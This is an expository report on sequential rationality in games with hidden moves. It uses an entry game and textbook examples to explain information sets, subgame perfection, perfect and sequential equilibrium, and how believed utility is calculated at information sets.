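# Sequential rationality at information sets: believed utility and best responses in games with hidden moves

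## Game trees, hidden moves and strategies

Sequential rationality is a condition on players' plans in a game with several moves. A plan that meets it is the best one available from the start of the game and from every later point at which the player might have to move, including points that nobody expects play to reach. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, built a concept of equilibrium on this idea, requiring each decision to be "part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game". The condition is easy to state for chess, where both players see the whole board. It is harder to state for card games, sealed bids and secret investments, where a player may have to choose without knowing the current position, and the best choice may depend on that position.

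### Histories, payoffs and chance

Game theorists draw a game with hidden moves as a tree, which they call its extensive form. A history, h, is the sequence of moves made so far, and each history is one node of the tree. The empty history is the root. At every history where play continues, one player picks an action, which makes the history one step longer. A terminal history, z, ends the game and gives each player i a payoff uᵢ(z). The trees here are finite.

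In *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) assume that players compare gambles over terminal histories by expected payoff, so the sizes of payoffs matter as well as their order. For example, such a player prefers a sure payoff of 2 to a coin toss between 0 and 3.

The entry game is a small example with all the features that matter. Player 1 is a firm that can stay out of a market (Out) or enter it by one of two routes, A and B. Out ends the game. If player 1 enters, player 2, the firm already in the market, learns that player 1 has entered but not by which route, and replies with F (fight), l or r. The table lists the payoffs, with player 1's first. Every cell in the Out row is the same because player 2 doesn't move after Out.

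| | F | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A | 0, 0 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

The tree has seven terminal histories: ⟨Out⟩, and one for each combination of a route and a reply, such as ⟨A, l⟩. Angle brackets mark a history, and round brackets, as in (A, l), mark a pair of strategies. The distinction matters because (Out, F) is a valid pair of strategies even though no history contains both moves.

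Many games include random events, such as a shuffled deck or a roll of dice. The game tree represents these as moves by a fictitious player, chance, whose actions have fixed probabilities that everyone knows. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a two-player toy card game. A dealer gives each player one card from a three-card deck (jack, queen, king), so chance has six possible actions, each with probability 1/6. A short round of betting follows. The entry game has no chance moves.

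### Information sets and perfect recall

An information set, I, is a set of histories at which the same player moves and which that player cannot tell apart. In the entry game, Player 2's only information set is {⟨A⟩, ⟨B⟩}, and Player 1's contains just the root. A game has perfect information when every information set contains a single history, as in chess.

Bonanno (2018), in *Game Theory*, gives the example of a professor who prints an exam on white and pink paper and hands out the colours so that neighbours never share one. The questions may differ between the two colours, or the professor may be bluffing and the questions are identical. A student who has not studied can leave the page blank and get a C, or copy from a good neighbour and get an A if the versions are identical and an F if they differ. The student's information set contains two histories, one in which the versions differ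 and one in which they are identical.

Every history in an information set must offer the same actions. Otherwise, as Osborne and Rubinstein point out, the player could work out the history from the list of options. The histories can differ in length. In another of Bonanno's examples, an employer offers a job to one of two candidates and, if that candidate declines, to the other, without revealing whether anyone has already declined it. A candidate who receives an offer therefore cannot tell whether the history contains one move or two.

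An information set records what the rules of the game let a player observe, but a player may infer much more. If player 2 in the entry game is sure that player 1 would never choose B, player 2 can conclude from player 1's entry that the history is ⟨A⟩. Osborne and Rubinstein treat information sets as part of the description of the game, whereas inferences come from conjectures about how the other players behave. Most of the difficulty with hidden moves comes from those conjectures.

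The theory needs one restriction on information sets, perfect recall, which means that no player forgets their own past moves or what they once knew. Formally, player i's record at a history h lists, in order, the information sets that i has met along h and the actions that i took there. Perfect recall holds if, for every player i, any two histories in the same information set of i have the same record. A game violates it if a player forgets which action they took earlier, a chance move they once saw, or whether they have moved at all. The entry game satisfies it because nobody moves twice.

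### Strategies

A pure strategy names one action at each of a player's information sets. In the entry game, each player has three pure strategies. Player 2 would like to play l after A and r after B, for a payoff of 3 either way, but this is not a strategy, because player 2 cannot see whether A or B was played.

The number of pure strategies multiplies as information sets are added. In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. A strategy must specify an action at every information set, even where that looks redundant. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game in which player 1 can choose R, which ends play at once, or L, after which player 2 moves and player 1 then picks ℓ or r. Player 1 has four pure strategies, two of which combine R with an instruction for a later move that R rules out. Such instructions have no effect when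 all players follow their strategies, but sequential rationality is largely a condition on them.

Players can also randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a single lottery over complete pure strategies, drawn before play begins. A behaviour strategy has a separate lottery over actions at each information set. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, found the second approach more convenient for solving a three-player poker game, and worked with what he called "behavior parameters", the probabilities of each action in each situation. One reason it is more convenient is that it takes fewer numbers to specify a strategy, six in Kuhn poker compared with 63 for a mixed strategy.

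Under perfect recall, any mixed strategy can be replaced by a behaviour strategy that gives the same outcome probabilities, a result that goes back to the mathematician Harold Kuhn. Osborne (2018), in the lecture slides *ECO2030*, shows the conversion for a player who first chooses A or B and, after B, may later choose E or F. Suppose the mixed strategy puts probability 0.4 on the plan AE, 0.1 on AF, 0.3 on BE and 0.2 on BF. The matching behaviour strategy plays B with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and at the later information set plays E with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Whatever the other players do, each terminal history has the same probability under both strategies. If the mixed strategy never plays B, the division is 0/0 and any choice between E and F will do. This choice does not affect the outcome probabilities, but it matters in theories that also restrict moves off the expected path.

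Without perfect recall, the equivalence can fail. Osborne and Rubinstein give a one-player game in which the player cannot tell whether they have already moved. The payoff is 1 if the player chooses a and then b, and 0 if they choose b first or a twice. Both decisions lie in one information set, so a pure strategy must choose the same action each time. Every pure strategy therefore gives a payoff of 0, as does every mixture of pure strategies. A player who tosses a fair coin separately at each decision gets the payoff of 1 with probability 1/4. The rest of this report assumes perfect recall.

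We write σᵢ for player i's behaviour strategy, σ for the strategy profile, which contains one such strategy for each player, and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. At information set I, σ assigns probability σ(a | I) to action a.

### How likely a history is, and what a profile pays

A strategy profile determines how likely play is to pass through any given history. If h = ⟨a₁, …, aₖ⟩, and I₁, …, Iₖ are the information sets at which these actions come up, then

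P(h) = σ(a₁ | I₁) × σ(a₂ | I₂) × … × σ(aₖ | Iₖ).

Where chance moves, its fixed probability takes the place of the corresponding factor. The probability of reaching an information set is the sum over the histories in it:

P(I) = Σ P(h), over all h in I.

Perfect recall guarantees that play passes through I at most once, so the sum counts nothing twice. An information set is reached, under σ, if P(I) > 0, and unreached if P(I) = 0. Player i's expected utility weighs each terminal payoff by its probability:

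Uᵢ(σ) = Σ P(z) uᵢ(z), over all terminal histories z.

Suppose that in the entry game player 1 chooses Out with probability 0.5, A with 0.3 and B with 0.2, and that player 2 replies l with probability 0.75 and r with 0.25. Then P(⟨A⟩) = 0.3 and P(⟨B⟩) = 0.2, so play reaches player 2's information set with probability 0.5. The history ⟨A, l⟩ has probability 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, and the others follow in the same way. Player 1's expected utility is

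0.5 × 2 + 0.225 × 4 + 0.075 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.125,

and the same sum with player 2's payoffs comes to 2.05.

We write P(z | h) for the probability of reaching z once play is at h. It is the product of the action probabilities after h if z continues h, and zero otherwise. Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, introduce it as the ratio P(z)/P(h), which equals the product when P(h) is positive. The product is also defined when P(h) is zero. If player 1 stays out for certain and player 2 plans F, then P(⟨A⟩) = 0 and the ratio is 0/0, but P(⟨A, F⟩ | ⟨A⟩) is 1. A profile therefore determines what would happen after a history that it never reaches, but not how likely ⟨A⟩ is compared with ⟨B⟩ when player 2 unexpectedly finds that player 1 has entered.

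### Nash equilibrium and an empty threat

A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone, that is, if for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ

Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(σ).

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

The profile (A, l) is a Nash equilibrium of the entry game. Player 1 gets 4 from A, and would get 2 from Out and 1 from B. Player 2 gets 3 from l, and would get 1 from r and 0 from F.

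(Out, F) is also a Nash equilibrium. If player 2 will fight, entering by either route gives player 1 a payoff of 0, while Out gives 2. Player 2 also gets 2, and changing its reply would not affect that because player 1 never enters.

The second equilibrium is hard to believe because it keeps player 1 out with a threat that player 2 would not want to carry out. Fighting (F) gives player 2 a payoff of 0 after either A or B. After A, player 2 would get 3 from l and 1 from r, and after B, 1 from l and 3 from r. F is therefore a mistake even if player 2 does not know which route player 1 took. If player 1 understood this, they would expect a different reply, and if that reply were l, they would enter by A and get 4.

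Nash equilibrium allows the threat because expected utility multiplies each terminal payoff by P(z), and under (Out, F) every history that contains a reply has probability zero. Changing a strategy only in a part of the tree that play never reaches therefore leaves expected utility for the whole game unchanged. Graf and colleagues make the same diagnosis with a simpler tree that has no hidden moves. Player 1 can end the game with payoffs (1, 2) or hand the move to player 2, who chooses between (0, 0) and (2, 1). It is a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to end the game while player 2 plans to choose (0, 0), but that plan is also an empty threat.

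The entry game has many more equilibria of this kind. Out is a best response for player 1 whenever A's expected payoff is at most 2, that is, whenever player 2's probabilities for l and r satisfy 4σ(l) + σ(r) ≤ 2. (B's payoff never exceeds 1, so player 1 never prefers it to Out.) Player 2 can therefore keep player 1 out by fighting half the time and playing l otherwise, or by always playing r, which involves no fighting.

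The profile (Out, r) is harder to judge. F is wrong after either route, but r is player 2's best reply to B and is worse than l after A. Whether r is an empty threat or a sensible plan depends on how likely player 2 would think each route was if entry occurred, and the strategies don't determine this because P(I) = 0. Kreps and Wilson therefore add to σ a belief system μ, which gives each history h in each information set I a probability μ(h | I). The player who moves at I can then calculate a believed utility, U^B(σ, μ | I), for each plan.

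## Why subgame perfection is too weak when moves are hidden

The empty threat in (Out, F) survives because Nash equilibrium evaluates strategies only from the start of the game. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed also evaluating them at every later point where the rest of the tree forms a game of its own. In *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) calls this concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, the simplest refinement of Nash equilibrium. A refinement is an extra condition that rules out some of the equilibria. Subgame perfection removes empty threats from games with perfect information, but it doesn't rule out any Nash equilibria in the entry game.

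### Subgames and Selten's requirement

A history h at which play continues, together with every history that continues it, forms a subgame if each information set lies either wholly inside this part of the tree or wholly outside it. The history h must then be alone in its information set. Any other history in that set would also lie inside the subgame and so continue h, which would mean that one player met the same information set twice on a single path, and perfect recall rules this out. The whole game is a subgame of itself, and every other subgame is a proper subgame.

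The restriction ensures that players can treat a subgame as a separate game. If an information set lay partly outside the subgame, the player moving there would not know whether play was in the subgame and would have to choose one action for both cases. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives Selten's argument for looking at subgames: once play reaches a subgame, everything outside it is strategically irrelevant, so a plan that players would follow in the whole game must also be one they would follow in the subgame.

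Selten's requirement is that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Write

Uᵢ(σ | h) = Σ P(z | h) uᵢ(z), over all terminal histories z,

for the payoff that player i expects once play is at h. A profile σ is subgame perfect if, for every history h that starts a subgame, every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | h) ≤ Uᵢ(σ | h).

When h is the root, the inequality is Nash's condition. At later histories it also constrains play after h when P(h) = 0, because P(z | h) depends only on what players do after h.

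The two-move game of Graf and colleagues shows the effect. Player 1 chooses either b, which ends the game with payoffs (1, 2), or a, which lets player 2 choose between x, with payoffs (0, 0), and y, with payoffs (2, 1). The history ⟨a⟩ starts a proper subgame in which player 2 makes the only decision, so its only Nash equilibrium is y. Player 1 therefore chooses a, which yields 2, over b, which yields 1, and (a, y) is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

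The requirement also removes a range of equilibria in which player 2 randomises. If player 2 plans y with probability q, player 1 expects 2q from a, so b is a best response whenever q ≤ 1/2. The profiles with b and q ≤ 1/2 are all Nash equilibria, but they fail the requirement at ⟨a⟩, where any q below 1 lowers player 2's expected payoff.

This method of working from the end of a game to its start is called backward induction. Van Damme traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1912, but Kaminski (2019), in *Generalized Backward Induction*, calls its origins murky and writes that Zermelo's analysis of chess relied on a different principle.

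Subgame perfection can also work when some moves are hidden, as long as they are hidden inside a subgame. In an example from *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996), player 1 can end the game with payoffs (5, 4) or continue to a second stage. There player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L, C or R without seeing player 1's choice.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
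| U | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| D | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

Suppose player 2 plans to toss a coin between L and C. The second stage is then worth at most 4 to player 1, and ending the game at once is part of a Nash equilibrium. But the second stage is a subgame, since both players know that it has begun, and its equilibria give player 1 a payoff of 8, 7 or 6. Player 1 must therefore start the second stage in every subgame perfect equilibrium. No strategy in this game is dominated (never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), so looking for dominated strategies would not have revealed the problem with the Nash equilibrium.

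Hillas and Kohlberg describe the general method for finding a subgame perfect equilibrium. One starts with the subgames nearest the ends of the tree, replaces each with the payoffs of one of its equilibria, and repeats this until only the root remains. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium at each step, so every finite game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium.

### The entry game has no proper subgame

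Play continues at three histories in the entry game: the root, ⟨A⟩ and ⟨B⟩. No subgame starts at ⟨A⟩ or ⟨B⟩, because the part of the tree starting at either one contains only one of the two histories in player 2's information set {⟨A⟩, ⟨B⟩}. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

(Out, F) is therefore subgame perfect, as are (Out, r) and all the mixtures that keep player 1 out. (Out, F) is the hardest of these to accept, because fighting is a mistake whichever route player 1 took.

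The hidden move can also be a chance move. In the lecture notes *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, Slantchev (2008) describes a game in which player 1 receives, by chance, either a game theory book or a Star Trek manual and decides whether to wrap it and offer it to player 2. Player 2 must accept or refuse without knowing which book it is. Player 2 gets 1 from accepting the game theory book and 0 from refusing it, and gets 0 from accepting the manual and −1 from refusing it, so accepting is better by 1 in both cases. Player 1 gets 1 if player 2 accepts, −1 if player 2 refuses, and 0 from not offering.

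In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 never offers a book and player 2 refuses every offer. Player 1 knows which book chance has picked, but the part of the tree that follows contains only some of the nodes in player 2's information set. There is again no proper subgame, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

### Splitting player 1's decision in two

In a redrawn version of the entry game, player 1 first chooses between Out and In, then, after In, between A and B. Player 2 still learns only that player 1 has entered, and the payoffs do not change.

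The history ⟨In⟩ starts a proper subgame. It contains player 1's choice of route and the whole of player 2's information set, which is now {⟨In, A⟩, ⟨In, B⟩}. Its payoffs are the A and B rows of the original table:

| | F | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

Player 2 never plays F in an equilibrium of this subgame, because l and r both give player 2 a higher payoff whether player 1 chooses A or B. A gives player 1 more than B against both l (4 versus 1) and r (1 versus 0), so player 1 chooses A. Player 2's best reply to A is l, so the subgame's only Nash equilibrium is (A, l), which gives player 1 a payoff of 4. Out gives only 2, so player 1 enters. Subgame perfection therefore rules out every equilibrium in which player 1 stays out, including the one that relies on the threat to fight.

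The two trees seem to describe the same situation. Player 1 can still end up in the same three positions, and player 2 observes the same thing before replying. If we merge the two plans that begin with Out, which differ only in an instruction that player 1 never uses, both trees give the same payoff table. Van Damme makes the same point with a game in which player 1 either takes a safe payoff or plays a small simultaneous game with player 2. Subgame perfection leaves one equilibrium if player 2 hears that player 1 has given up the safe payoff, and admits another if player 2 does not. Yet whether player 2 hears this appears inessential, because player 2's choice has no effect if player 1 has taken the safe payoff.

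Game theorists disagree about how troubling this is. Hillas and Kohlberg hold that the payoff table contains everything needed for strategic analysis, since a player who had to commit to a plan in advance could consider every issue that might come up during play. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten instead called the table an inadequate representation of the tree, because it does not show which equilibria are subgame perfect.

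The disagreement matters more for r than for F. Splitting player 1's decision gives player 2 a reason to expect A after entry, and that reason counts against r, which is a good reply to B. Someone who thinks the two trees describe different games can accept different verdicts on r. But F is a bad reply to both routes in both trees, so the order of player 1's decisions should not affect the verdict on F.

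Redrawing the tree does not always produce a subgame. Suppose that before the redrawn entry game begins, player 1 alone sees the result of a coin toss that affects nobody's payoff. Player 2's information set now holds four histories, two after heads and two after tails. The part of the tree that starts at ⟨heads, In⟩ contains only two of them, so it is no longer a subgame, and (Out, F) is subgame perfect again. Hillas and Kohlberg use a similar device, a chance move, unseen by player 2, that determines which of two routes pays player 1 more. They remark that it is then difficult to present the game so that subgame perfection has any force.

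### What backward induction over subgames can recover

Game theorists applied backward induction to games with hidden moves for decades before Kaminski formally proved that it gave the right answers. His generalised backward induction works on a smaller tree, called the agenda, containing only the histories that start subgames. At each step it removes one or more subgames that do not overlap, replaces them with the payoffs of a subgame perfect equilibrium, and records the strategies that produced those payoffs. Trying every choice of equilibrium along the way produces all the subgame perfect equilibria and nothing else. The result covers finite games and many infinite ones, including games with unlimited length or a continuum of actions.

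Kaminski generalises the procedure and the range of games it covers, but keeps the usual definition of a subgame, in which each information set lies wholly inside or wholly outside. In the redrawn entry game, the agenda has two nodes, the root and ⟨In⟩. The procedure replaces the subgame at ⟨In⟩ with the payoffs (4, 3), and player 1 then chooses In. In the original entry game, the agenda has only one node, so there is no proper subgame to replace, and Kaminski notes that the method offers no benefit in this case.

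Subgame perfection can also leave implausible equilibria in games with many subgames. Kaminski's example is a vote in the Roman Senate on the fate of a freedman. Three blocs vote by majority, first on whether to put him to death and, if not, on whether to banish or acquit him. Two of the blocs prefer banishment to acquittal, yet all three voting to acquit is an equilibrium of the second vote, because no bloc can change the result alone. The second vote can follow four patterns of first-round votes and has three equilibria (without randomising) after each, which already makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Kaminski gets a single equilibrium by ruling out weakly dominated votes, a step he describes as ad hoc. He leaves open whether backward induction can be adapted to refinements other than subgame perfection.

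The voting problem has a different source from the problem in the entry game. Requiring a best response at every information set would remove F in the entry game, but it would not remove the unwanted votes, because each bloc already responds optimally to what it correctly expects the others to do.

### Why a best response needs a belief

The natural fix is to drop subgames and require a best response at each information set. To compare actions at an information set I, a player has to weight each history h in I, and the obvious weight is its conditional probability, P(h)/P(I). For example, if player 1 chooses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2, player 2 should give ⟨A⟩ a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and ⟨B⟩ a weight of 0.4.

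The weight P(h)/P(I) is defined at reached information sets, but Nash equilibrium already requires players to best respond there. If a player could gain an amount g at a reached set I by changing strategy there and later, the same change would raise the player's expected utility for the whole game by P(I) × g, so the original strategy could not have been a best response. The new requirement would add something only at unreached sets, where Nash equilibrium leaves players free to plan badly. But P(h) and P(I) are both zero at those sets, so the weight is 0/0, which is undefined.

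Taking a limit does not settle the matter. Let player 1 intend to stay out but choose A with a small probability αε and B with βε, where α and β are positive constants. The weight on ⟨A⟩ is

αε / (αε + βε) = α / (α + β),

which does not change as ε shrinks to zero. With α = β it is 1/2, and with α = 1 and β = 3 it is 1/4. If B has probability ε² and A has probability ε, the weight on ⟨A⟩ tends to 1. Every one of these strategies converges to Out, so Out is compatible with any weight from 0 to 1.

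F is a worse reply after both histories, so it is worse under any weights. The weights do matter for the choice between l and r, and in most games an action is good at some histories in the information set and bad at others. A general requirement therefore needs weights that come from somewhere other than the strategies.

### Small mistakes and explicit beliefs

Selten's own answer, in *Reexamination*, was to make sure that no information set is unreached. He conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature, gave the 1965 concept its present name of subgame perfection, and introduced a stricter one. Players now make mistakes. A player who intends to choose action a at information set I with probability σ(a | I) actually does so with probability

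(1 − ε) σ(a | I) + ε m(a | I),

where ε is a small positive number and m gives every action some positive probability. Both may differ from one information set to another. Each player chooses the best intentions given that everyone, including that player, may slip. A profile is a perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of such equilibria as the mistakes vanish. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has one and that all perfect equilibria are subgame perfect.

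In the entry game, player 1 now sometimes enters by accident, so player 2's reply always has some chance of affecting the payoffs. F is never the best reply, whatever the mix of accidents, so (Out, F) is not perfect. (Out, r) is perfect, because the definition requires only that some pattern of vanishing mistakes support the profile. In one such pattern, accidental entry takes route B three times as often as route A, and player 2 expects 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 from r and 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 from l.

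Kreps and Wilson instead made the weights part of the solution. They call the pair (σ, μ) an assessment, and each player must respond optimally to the beliefs in μ, even at unreached information sets. No belief about ⟨A⟩ and ⟨B⟩ can justify F. Anyone defending r must claim that player 2 would consider B at least as likely as A, and others can then question whether that is reasonable. Van Damme considers these explicit beliefs the main innovation of sequential equilibrium, because they gave game theorists a language for debating which equilibria are plausible. The concept is otherwise close to Selten's. Kreps and Wilson still use small mistakes to restrict beliefs, but they require best responses only in the limit. For almost all payoffs, the two concepts select the same equilibria.

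Later work on computing equilibria also moved from subgames to beliefs. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, describe earlier experiments in which Konicki and co-workers used Kaminski's procedure to help build simplified models of complex games from simulations. The models improved faster with subgame perfect equilibria than with unrefined Nash equilibria. The new algorithm in the 2026 paper computes assessments.

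### When every information set holds one history

With perfect information, the belief-based requirement and subgame perfection select the same strategies. Each information set I contains a single history h, so the only possible belief is μ(h | I) = 1, whether or not play reaches h. The believed utility at I is then Uᵢ(σ | h), and sequential rationality requires that the player who moves at h cannot raise it by changing strategy. Every history at which play continues starts a subgame, because no information set contains a second history that the subgame would leave out.

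A subgame perfect profile clearly passes this test, because in each subgame no player can gain, and that includes the player who moves first. The converse needs one more step, since subgame perfection also restricts players who do not move at h. Let j be such a player, and consider the histories h′ at which j might make a first move after h. Player j's expected payoff at h is

Uⱼ(σ | h) = Σ P(h′ | h) Uⱼ(σ | h′) + c,

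where c collects the payoffs from paths on which j never moves again. Player j has no influence on c or on the probabilities P(h′ | h), because only other players and chance move between h and h′. Sequential rationality at each h′ means that j cannot raise any of the terms Uⱼ(σ | h′), and so j cannot raise the sum. No player can gain in any subgame, and the profile is subgame perfect.

The argument depends on μ(h | I) = 1. When an information set contains two or more histories, the best response of the player who moves there can vary with that player's belief. Whether sequential rationality still guarantees subgame perfection then depends on which beliefs the theory allows.

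## Believed utility: valuing a position one cannot identify

Player 2's choice between l and r in the entry game depends on how likely each route is. Believed utility gives each reply a single value by combining a belief about the route with the players' strategies.

### The formula

The probabilities μ(h | I) in a belief system add up to 1 within each information set. Authors usually omit sets with only one history. A belief system for the entry game is therefore a single number, p = μ(⟨A⟩ | I), and ⟨B⟩ has probability 1 − p.

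These conditional beliefs describe what a player would think if asked to move at I, even when the player is certain beforehand that this will not happen. An assessment (σ, μ) can contain any belief system, including one that contradicts σ. Equilibrium concepts add conditions to rule out bad combinations of σ and μ.

Let i be the player who moves at I. If i knew that the history was h, the value of the position would be Uᵢ(σ | h), the expected payoff from h onwards. Believed utility averages these values:

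U^B(σ, μ | I) = Σ μ(h | I) Uᵢ(σ | h), over all h in I.

The formula uses only the belief at I. It does not depend on other players' beliefs or on the beliefs that player i would hold at later information sets. It also excludes outcomes reached without passing through I. For example, player 2 gets 2 when player 1 stays out, but that payoff does not affect the value of a reply to entry.

Graf et al. and Konicki et al. call this quantity believed utility. The name is recent, but the idea goes back at least to Kreps and Wilson. Other works identify the same quantity by a description or a symbol. An earlier edition of Bonanno's textbook, *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), treats it as the player's expected payoff at the information set. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) describes it as expected utility conditional on being in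 information set I and having a given belief system, and *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) uses the term conditional expected payoffs.

### A calculation from start to finish

The textbook works through an example with three players. Player 1 chooses a, b or c. After c, player 2 chooses d or e, and player 3 then chooses between two actions, here called m and n, without seeing player 2's choice. Player 3's information set is {⟨c, d⟩, ⟨c, e⟩}, and player 3's payoffs are as follows.

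| History | m | n |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨c, d⟩ | 3 | 1 |
| ⟨c, e⟩ | 0 | 1 |

Suppose player 3 plans to play m with probability 1/5 and n with probability 4/5, and believes the two histories are equally likely.

The calculation starts with the continuation probabilities. From ⟨c, d⟩, play ends at ⟨c, d, m⟩ with probability 1/5 and at ⟨c, d, n⟩ with probability 4/5. The probabilities from ⟨c, e⟩ are the same, because player 3's plan cannot depend on a move that player 3 has not seen.

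Multiplying by the payoffs gives the value of each history:

U₃(σ | ⟨c, d⟩) = 1/5 × 3 + 4/5 × 1 = 7/5,

U₃(σ | ⟨c, e⟩) = 1/5 × 0 + 4/5 × 1 = 4/5.

Finally, player 3 averages over the histories, using the belief as weights:

U^B(σ, μ | I) = 1/2 × 7/5 + 1/2 × 4/5 = 11/10.

Playing m for certain would be worth 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/2, so player 3's plan is not the best one under this belief.

The belief is also open to criticism. In the textbook's strategy profile, player 2 chooses d with probability 3/4, so once player 1 has chosen c, the history is ⟨c, d⟩ with the same probability. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the plan is worth 3/4 × 7/5 + 1/4 × 4/5 = 5/4 and m is worth 9/4. The formula gives an answer for either belief but does not determine which one player 3 should hold.

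### Averaging over histories, actions or outcomes

Konicki and colleagues write believed utility both as a sum over histories and as a sum over actions. To get from one to the other, note that any continuation of h begins with some action a at I, and that player i takes a with the same probability σ(a | I) at every history in I. That probability can therefore move outside the sum over histories. Write

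U^B(σ, μ | I, a) = Σ μ(h | I) Uᵢ(σ | ⟨h, a⟩), over all h in I,

for the believed utility of taking action a at I and following σ afterwards. Then

U^B(σ, μ | I) = Σ σ(a | I) U^B(σ, μ | I, a), over all actions a at I.

Graf and colleagues derive this form line by line. In the example, m is worth 3/2 and n is worth 1, so the plan is worth 1/5 × 3/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 11/10, as before. A player who randomises at I gets a weighted average of the action values, so a search for better plans can focus on pure ones.

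It is also possible to sum over terminal histories:

The believed utility at information set I is U^B(σ, μ | I) = Σ uᵢ(z) [Σ μ(h | I) P(z | h)], where the outer sum is over all terminal histories z and the inner sum is over the histories h in I.

The term in brackets is the probability that player i assigns to outcome z on reaching I. For player 3 these probabilities are 1/10 for ⟨c, d, m⟩, 4/10 for ⟨c, d, n⟩, 1/10 for ⟨c, e, m⟩ and 4/10 for ⟨c, e, n⟩. Weighting the payoffs by them gives 11/10 again.

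Graf and colleagues point out that at most one term in each bracket's sum over h is positive. P(z | h) is zero unless z continues h. Under perfect recall, no path passes through I twice, so z continues at most one history in I and is counted at most once.

The forgetful player from Osborne and Rubinstein's example, who gets 1 only for choosing a and then b, shows what goes wrong otherwise. This player's one information set holds both the root and ⟨a⟩, and tossing a coin at each decision has an expected payoff of 1/4. The probabilities of reaching the two histories are 1 and 1/2, which add up to 3/2, so they are not probabilities of separate events. Dividing by their sum anyway gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the formula then yields

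2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The player is certain to reach this information set and learns nothing on arriving, so the value there should be 1/4. The sum counts the outcome ⟨a, b⟩ twice, once as a continuation of the root and once as a continuation of ⟨a⟩.

### The entry game as a function of player 2's belief

Player 2's reply ends the entry game, so the value of each reply at each history is just a payoff from the table. With belief p on ⟨A⟩,

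F is worth p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0,

l is worth p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + 2p,

r is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p.

Player 2's believed utility from l minus that from r is 4p − 2. Player 2 therefore does better with r if p is below 1/2, better with l if p is above 1/2, and equally well with either if p is 1/2.

| p | F | l | r | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | r |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | r |
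| 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | l or r |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | l |

F is never the best reply, and it is not worth mixing in. Playing F half the time and l otherwise is enough to keep player 1 out, but its believed utility is (1 + 2p)/2, half that of playing l alone.

The table also shows how much player 2 loses by not seeing the route. If player 2 could see it, they would always get 3. With the move hidden, the best reply is worth only 2 at p = 1/2, so finding out which route player 1 took would be worth 1 to player 2. At p = 0 and p = 1, player 2 is already certain, so finding out would be worth nothing.

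Out is compatible with every value of p, so an analyst can choose p = 1/4 to have player 2 reply with r, or p = 3/4 to have player 2 reply with l. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2026) objects to this freedom. Analysts often choose beliefs at unreached sets much as they choose strategies, but a strategy must be a best response, while the belief may have no comparable justification. Milchtaich argues that in a game of much the same form as this one, the belief needed to support r is no more reasonable than other beliefs, some of which favour l.

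### Reached information sets

At a reached information set, where the belief can be the conditional probability P(h)/P(I), believed utility is a familiar quantity. For any z that continues h, P(h) × P(z | h) = P(z), so substituting this belief into the formula gives

U^B(σ, μ | I) = Σ P(z) uᵢ(z) / P(I), over all z that pass through I.

This is player i's expected payoff conditional on reaching I, in the ordinary sense of probability theory.

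In the earlier profile, player 1 chooses Out, A and B with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and player 2 replies l with probability 0.75 and r with probability 0.25. After entry, player 2 believes with probability 0.6 that player 1 chose A, so l is worth 2.2, r is worth 1.8, and player 2's plan is worth 0.75 × 2.2 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 2.1. Player 1 enters with probability 0.5, and player 2 gets 2 if player 1 chooses Out. Player 2's expected utility for the whole game is therefore 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.05, which matches the direct calculation.

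When an information set I is unreached, P(I) is zero and the conditional expectation is undefined. The average over histories is still defined because μ gives the weights directly, so believed utility extends conditional expected utility to the whole tree.

Some unreached sets are easier to handle than others. By perfect recall, player i has taken the same actions on the way to every history in I, so the probabilities of those actions are a common factor in P(h) and P(I) and cancel. Milchtaich concludes that a player's own past strategy does not affect the conditional probabilities, as long as play can reach I.

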